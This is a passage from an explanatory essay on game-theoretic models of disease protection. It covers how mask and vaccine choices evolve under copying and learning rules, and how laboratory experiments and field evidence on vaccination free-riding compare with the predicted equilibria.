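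If nobody wears a mask, the mild strain displaces the severe one and infects two thirds of the population. The gain from wearing a mask is then 1.4 per unit of time. When more than 31% of susceptible people wear masks, the severe strain spreads better and replaces the mild one. At that threshold the gain jumps from 1.2 to 2.3, because even weak protection against a severe illness is worth having. It then falls slowly to 2.0 when everyone wears a mask.

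At a cost of 1.7, the population can be stable with either nobody or everybody wearing a mask, and the tipping point is at 31%. If nobody wears one, the average loss per unit of time is about 0.67. If everyone does, half the population is infected with the severe strain, and the average loss is about 4.85, including the cost of the masks. Each person is still right to wear a mask, given that the severe strain is circulating.

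With some mutation between the strains, the gain would rise steeply rather than jump, and several equilibria would remain if the rise were steep enough. If masks worked better against the severe strain instead, and both strains still lasted equally long, wider use would favour the mild strain. The gain would then drop at the switch, so unequal protection would not create several equilibria. Whether it does depends on which strain masks stop better and on how unequal the protection is.

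## Do learning models and real people reach the predicted share?

At a mask price of 1.50 a day, two thirds of susceptible people wear masks at equilibrium, but nobody in the mask game calculates this share. Whether a population reaches it depends on how people change their choices. Game theorists describe these changes with a revision protocol, a rule for how often people switch from one option to another. Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007) surveys the main protocols.

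### Copying others and comparing options

Under one protocol, each person occasionally looks at someone chosen at random. If the other person's choice pays better, the observer copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population this produces the replicator dynamics, which for masks are

dz/dt = kz(1 − z)(G − C).

Here k sets how fast people react, and z(1 − z) reflects how often a wearer and a non-wearer meet.

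Under Smith dynamics, people consider an option whether or not anyone uses it. They switch at a rate proportional to the advantage:

dz/dt = k(1 − z)(G − C) if G is above C

dz/dt = −kz(C − G) if G is below C.

The table shows both rules for the mask example, with infection at its long-run level for each share. With k set at 0.1, a person who would gain 1.00 a day by switching does so after ten days on average under Smith dynamics.

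| Share wearing masks | Daily saving from a mask, minus its price | Change in share per day, replicator | Change in share per day, Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.49 | +0.05 points | +4.9 points |
| 50% | 0.17 | +0.42 points | +0.83 points |
| 67% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.17 | −0.27 points | −1.33 points |
| 99% | −0.48 | −0.05 points | −4.8 points |

Both rules push the share towards two thirds from either side, because the gain from a mask falls as more people wear one. Any rule under which the better option gains users would do the same. The share always moves in the direction that raises the potential function from earlier, which has its only peak at two thirds.

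The replicator and Smith dynamics differ most when almost nobody or almost everyone wears a mask. When only 1% of people wear masks, there is hardly anyone to copy, so the replicator dynamics start about a hundred times more slowly than the Smith dynamics. If nobody wears one, copying never starts, even though a mask would save its wearer 0.50 a day more than it costs. The replicator dynamics can therefore stop at a share that is not an equilibrium, which the Smith dynamics never do.

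Sandholm considers this an important advantage of the Smith dynamics. To justify an equilibrium as a prediction, he wants a rule that responds smoothly to payoffs, needs little information, favours better options and stops only at equilibria. Of the five well-known rules he compares, only Smith's meets all four conditions. People who follow it need to know only the payoffs of their current choice and the alternative.

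### When people and infection change at similar speeds

The table assumes that infection settles before many people change their minds. If infection and behaviour change together, the gain from a mask depends on the current infected fraction, which lags behind behaviour.

Suppose an outbreak has just begun and 1% of the population is infected. A mask then saves 0.03 a day, so people wearing one take it off. Infection climbs past one half before enough people put masks back on, and it is still above one half when two thirds are wearing them. More people then put masks on, the share overshoots two thirds, and infection falls below one half.

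Solving the equations near the equilibrium shows that, under the replicator dynamics, the share overshoots if k is above 0.1. At that value, people respond to a difference of 1.00 a day over roughly ten days, which is also how long an infection lasts. If they react ten times as fast, mask wearing rises and falls in waves about six weeks long, and each overshoot is about a third as large as the last. Under Smith dynamics, the share begins to overshoot at about two thirds of the speed needed under the replicator dynamics.

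These waves die out however fast people react, because infection tends to return to the level that current behaviour supports. Permanent waves need another cause, such as the conformity in Liu and colleagues' model.

### Why faster learning can mean more infection

Theodorakopoulos and colleagues found that infection settles at a higher level when people learn about it more often. In their model, computer users learn the infected fraction at rate u and then decide whether to pay for complete protection. When a computer recovers, its owner starts out protected, as if the repair had included new security software.

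If infection stays below the level at which protection is worthwhile, an owner drops protection on receiving the next update. Frequent updates therefore shorten the time that recovered computers spend protected. The infected fraction settles at

I = (1 − 1/R0)/(1 + γ/u),

unless this is above the threshold, the cost of protection divided by the cost of infection. In that case it settles at the threshold.

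With an R0 of 3 and infections that last ten days, 6% of computers are infected in the long run if owners receive news every 100 days, and 33% if they receive it every ten days. If protection costs half as much as an infection, the infected fraction rises with more frequent news until it levels off at 50%, when news comes every 3.3 days. Infection is therefore lowest when owners receive no news, because they then keep their protection.

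The result depends on the assumption that recovered users start out protected. If they started out unprotected, nobody would have protection to drop while infection was below the threshold, so infection would rise to two thirds or to the threshold, whichever was lower, at any update rate. In the mask game, too, the equilibrium infection level does not depend on how fast people adjust.

Theodorakopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern when users respond gradually instead of at a sharp threshold. They also simulated an outbreak using records of Bluetooth contacts between 41 devices that people carried at a conference for about three days. Infection was again higher with more frequent updates. Because the protection decisions were simulated, this result does not show that real people drop protection this way.

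### Imitating people who did well

The replicator dynamics assume that people compare average payoffs, but someone deciding about a flu vaccine may know only how one colleague fared last winter. Fu, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2011) modelled this for a flu-like disease in *Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Behaviour on Social Networks*. After each season, a person compares their outcome with that of one other person and may copy the other's choice. As people get better at copying the more successful choice, vaccination falls, eventually below the level that rational individuals would choose.

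The reason is easiest to see in the equations that Xin, Gerberry and Just (2018), in *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage*, give for the same kind of imitation in a population without a network. A person with cost Ci copies a person with cost Cj with probability

1/(1 + e^(−s(Ci − Cj))),

where s measures how sharply people respond to differences in cost. Let x be an unvaccinated person's risk of infection, r the cost of a perfect vaccine and L the loss from infection. Vaccination stops changing when

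x tanh(s(L − r)/2) = (1 − x) tanh(sr/2).

The left side comes from vaccinated people meeting people who fell ill, which favours vaccination. The right side comes from vaccinated people meeting unvaccinated people who stayed healthy, which favours staying unvaccinated.

If s is very small, tanh is almost proportional to its argument, and the equation reduces to xL = r, the ordinary equilibrium. If s is very large, both tanh terms equal 1 and x must be one half. People then notice only who did better, not by how much, so going without the vaccine looks better as long as fewer than half of unvaccinated people fall ill.

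Xin and colleagues use a cost of 1 for the vaccine and 12 for infection. With these costs and an R0 of 3, 65% of people vaccinate at the ordinary equilibrium, and an unvaccinated person has a one in 12 risk of infection. Eleven out of 12 unvaccinated people therefore do slightly better than vaccinated people, and one does much worse. Sharp imitators copy whoever did better, however small the difference, so vaccination falls until only 54% of people vaccinate and half of unvaccinated people catch the disease.

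The same equation shows that imitation does not always lower coverage. Sharp imitators would vaccinate more than rational people if the vaccine cost more than half as much as the infection and over half the population would catch the disease with no one vaccinated. The shortfall also disappears if each person compares the average results of many vaccinated and unvaccinated people, because the rare serious losses then count in full.

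Fu and colleagues find that when people interact only with their neighbours on a network, coverage stays high over a range of low vaccine costs and collapses suddenly above a critical cost. Ndeffo Mbah, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks*, also compare imitators with people who maximise their expected payoff. A population of only payoff maximisers should settle at the Nash equilibrium, but imitation can lower coverage when vaccination is costly.

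Xin and colleagues showed that a small change to the copying rule can reverse the result. They replace the first 1 in the denominator with a number a, which they interpret as open-mindedness:

1/(a + e^(−s(Ci − Cj))).

This is equivalent to a two-step decision. With probability 1/a, a person considers copying someone, and otherwise they repeat last season's choice. If they do consider it, they copy with probability a/(a + e^(−s(Ci − Cj))), which is close to 1 unless the other person did much worse.

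The table solves their model for the same costs, an R0 of 3 and s = 0.5. Herd immunity requires 66.7% coverage.

| Open-mindedness, a | Share vaccinated | Risk of infection if unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary imitation) | 62.9% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 65.2% | 8.1% |
| 240 | 66.5% | 0.8% |

When a is 240, a vaccinated person who considers copying a healthy unvaccinated person does so 99.7% of the time. The reverse figure is 99.3%, so these switches nearly cancel out. But a vaccinated person copies someone who fell ill only about half the time, while someone who fell ill almost always copies a vaccinated person. Illness therefore has the most influence on what people learn, although few people fall ill.

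The reply proves that the pessimistic result depends on the exact form of the copying rule, but it gives less reason to expect high coverage in practice. At an open-mindedness of 240, people consider changing their choice only once in 240 flu seasons. They could consider it more often without moving the equilibrium, but only if they swapped choices almost regardless of small differences in outcome.

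Xin and colleagues support their general formula with an experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by not cooperating. Converted into their terms, the fitted values are about 1.1 for people who stopped cooperating and 0.45 for people who started. Both are far below 240, though willingness to copy may differ between that game and vaccination.

### Does the share respond in the right direction?

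Laboratory experiments can test whether the share of people who protect moves in the predicted direction when costs change, whether it matches the predicted level, and whether people are indifferent between protecting and not protecting. The evidence is strongest for the predicted direction.

Lim and Zhang ran the eight-player vaccination game with 384 students at a university in Hong Kong. Each session had 24 students, who played 20 rounds in groups that the computer reshuffled after every round. The instructions did not mention vaccines. Players could buy a "shield" for 5 points to avoid turning red. The experimenters kept this cost fixed and varied R0 and the loss from infection. Raising the loss should have the same effect as making the shield cheaper.

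| R0 | Loss from infection | Predicted number vaccinated, out of 8 | Observed number | Average loss avoided by vaccinating, at the observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 40 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 19.5 |

The predictions are for the equilibrium in which every player vaccinates with the same probability. The last column is calculated from the risks shown to players, assuming they choose independently at the observed rate. The observed numbers rise in the predicted order, with more players vaccinating when the loss was larger at a given R0 and when R0 was higher at a given ratio of loss to cost.

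In a further test with 96 students, Lim and Zhang changed only how an unvaccinated player's risk falls as others vaccinate. In the third row of the table, the risk falls slowly at first and then quickly. The new test replaced this curve with a straight line between the same endpoints, which lowers the risk at every point in between and reduces the predicted number of vaccinated players from 5.4 to 4. Vaccination fell significantly, so players responded to how much risk remained at intermediate coverage.

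In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) had 269 Rutgers University students play 24 rounds of a vaccination game in groups of eight to ten. Between rounds, players learned how many others had vaccinated and how many had fallen ill. The vaccine cost 20 or 60 points and halved both the risk of infection and the loss from it. About half of the players were "elderly" and lost more if infected. The share who vaccinated was 58% at the lower price and 49% at the higher one. It was 67% when the disease spread easily and 40% when it did not, and 62% among elderly players compared with 47% among young ones.

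Players were also less likely to vaccinate when more of the others had done so in the previous round, as expected when vaccination decisions are strategic substitutes. A player was 19 percentage points less likely to vaccinate if everyone else had vaccinated than if nobody had. The theory predicts a much stronger response, in which a player who expects everyone else to vaccinate never vaccinates.

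*Selfish-rational non-vaccination* (Böhm, Betsch and Korn, 2016) also found, in an experiment with an interactive vaccination game, that people made strategic decisions based on others' choices and that additional psychological factors mattered too.

*Using Game Theory to Examine Incentives in Influenza Vaccination Behavior*, by Gretchen Chapman of Rutgers and colleagues, describes another experiment, in which "young" players contributed more to herd immunity and the disease did more harm to "elderly" players. According to Rutgers University, young players were much more likely to vaccinate when their own reward depended on the group's result. This fits the theory, because such a reward gives players a reason to consider the benefit to others.

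### Is the level right?

In Lim and Zhang's game, observed vaccination was close to the prediction in the second row of the table, about a tenth below it in the third, and further away in the first and last. Players vaccinated too much when the theory predicted that nobody would, and too little when it predicted that nearly everybody would.

Ibuka and colleagues' results tend in the same direction. I solved their game using the table of risks given to players, for a group of ten that includes five elderly members. Assuming that players care only about their average points and do not randomise, the predicted shares are as follows.

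| Condition | Predicted share vaccinated | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Disease spreads less easily | 20% to 30% | 40% |
| Disease spreads easily | 70% | 67% |
| Vaccine costs 20 | 48% | 58% |
| Vaccine costs 60 | 45% | 49% |

The small effect of cost in this game is consistent with the theory. The risk drops sharply once a certain number of players have vaccinated, so a threefold difference in price changes the equilibrium by at most one player.

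Mistakes are one possible reason shares drift towards the middle. Under the logit rule, another revision protocol in Sandholm's survey, people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the difference between the options is small. In the mask example at a price of 1.50, if people choose the better option 73% of the time when it saves them 0.10 a day, the share who wear masks settles at 62% instead of 67%. If they need a saving of 0.50 a day to be that accurate, it settles at 56%.

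Mistakes of this kind do not explain all of Lim and Zhang's results. To match the first row of their table, players would have to choose the better option 73% of the time when it was worth 2 points more. To match the last row, they would have to reach 73% only when it was worth about 14 points more. In the second row, a few more players vaccinated than equilibrium predicts, but the logit rule predicts slightly fewer because it moves the share towards one half.

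Small rewards may have weakened the incentives. At the observed share in the last row, vaccinating was worth about 14.5 points more than not vaccinating, or 19 US cents. Players received this only if the computer picked that round for payment, and it picked one round in 20.

Some people also care about the others in the group. In *The willingness to vaccinate increases when vaccination protects others*, Böhm, Meier and colleagues had 297 people play a vaccination game. Participants were more willing to vaccinate to protect people who bore little responsibility for being unvaccinated than to protect people who were unwilling to vaccinate. Such concern lowers the effective cost of vaccinating. It could explain why some of Lim and Zhang's players vaccinated at a loss, but not why too few vaccinated when infection was costly.

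### Are people indifferent?

In three of the four versions of Lim and Zhang's game, vaccinating and not vaccinating should have been worth the same to every player, so the last column of that table should have been 5 in each. The figures were 4.1, 6.5 and 19.5. Players were close to indifferent in one version, and far from indifferent when infection cost 80.

Lim and Zhang conclude that players randomise, because groups did not settle on exactly the number needed for herd immunity. The totals do look random. Groups reached herd immunity in 9%, 79%, 33% and 67% of rounds in the four versions, close to the 10%, 74%, 32% and 66% expected if every player had vaccinated independently with the observed frequency.

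But fixed habits would produce almost the same totals. If 18 of the 24 students in a session always vaccinated and the other six never did, the computer would still draw groups with varying numbers of vaccinators, and in the last version these groups would reach herd immunity about 70% of the time. Only a record of individual players' choices over the 20 rounds can distinguish the two explanations.

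After allowing for the price, the disease and the player's age group, Ibuka and colleagues found lasting differences in how inclined players were to vaccinate. A player whose inclination was one standard deviation above average had nearly three times an average player's odds of vaccinating. A population of identical people who all randomise with the same probability would show no such differences.

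Players who had been infected more often in earlier rounds were also more likely to vaccinate, even though each round started afresh and earlier infections gave no information about the current risk. The number of infections among the rest of the group had no significant effect once the vaccination rate was taken into account. People who learn mainly from their own infections resemble the imitators in Fu and colleagues' model more than they resemble players who calculate average payoffs.

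Economists have found a similar pattern in market-entry games, which are also games of strategic substitutes because entry becomes less profitable as more players enter. The total number of entrants is often close to what the mixed equilibrium predicts, although individual players do not appear to randomise as it prescribes. A group can therefore reach the predicted share while its members follow different rules of thumb, as Nash's mass-action interpretation allows.

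### Evidence outside the laboratory

In real epidemics, infection, fear, prices and government rules usually change together, which makes it harder to tell what people are responding to. The best-supported finding is that people protect themselves more when infection becomes more common. Philipson cites a survey of men in San Francisco that supports this, and Theodorakopoulos and colleagues base their model on research that found greater condom use where AIDS was more prevalent. They also cite evidence that people in Uganda avoided risky behaviour as HIV spread. But people who feared infection for any reason would do the same, so this evidence supports the direction of the response without confirming the calculation that the game assumes.

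During vaccine scares, uptake falls as the perceived cost rises, and it can recover slowly. *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs* (Fu, Zhuo and Chen, 2025) cites the whooping cough vaccine in England and Wales, where uptake had fallen to 30% by 1978 after fears about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, and did not reach 91% until 1992.

They explain slow recoveries of this kind with a model in which people copy one another's vaccination choices and the vaccine protects imperfectly. Over some range of costs, both high coverage and no vaccination are stable, so a population that has abandoned the vaccine stays without it until the cost falls well below the level at which people gave it up. In their simulations, coverage became more fragile even when only 2% of people held a fixed belief that the vaccine was riskier than it is.

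Slow copying towards a single equilibrium would produce much the same recovery in England and Wales, so the recovery does not require two stable outcomes. Uptake would rise from 30% to 91% in 14 years if the ratio of vaccinated to unvaccinated children grew by 25% a year. In the replicator dynamics, this ratio grows at a constant rate when the advantage of vaccinating stays constant. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether uptake stayed low after parents had come to see the vaccine as safe.

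Outside the lab, vaccine uptake is a weak test of these models because nobody can observe the cost people attach to a vaccine. Xin and colleagues mention that about half of Americans do not get a flu vaccine each year, and that an earlier game model fits this pattern. But a modeller who can choose the perceived cost can match many levels of uptake. Bauch and colleagues matched the smallpox polls in a similar way, by raising the assumed chance of an attack. A stronger test would be to estimate the costs from one outbreak and use them to predict uptake in another.

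Galizzi, Lau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions* that telling people most others are vaccinated may persuade them to follow the majority, or may convince them that they are safe without the vaccine. They randomly assigned 1,365 British adults to one of seven groups with different messages about coverage and measured their intentions to get vaccinated. A strong enough pull towards the majority would allow several equilibria, as conformity does in the mask game.

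Ntais and Talias's (2026) review, *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, finds support in surveys and experiments for free-riding motives, but also for the influence of trust, social norms, misinformation and mandates. Some unvaccinated people cannot easily get a vaccine, and a model that treats them as free riders would lead to the wrong policy recommendation. Ntais and Talias therefore advise fitting such models to data before using them to guide decisions.
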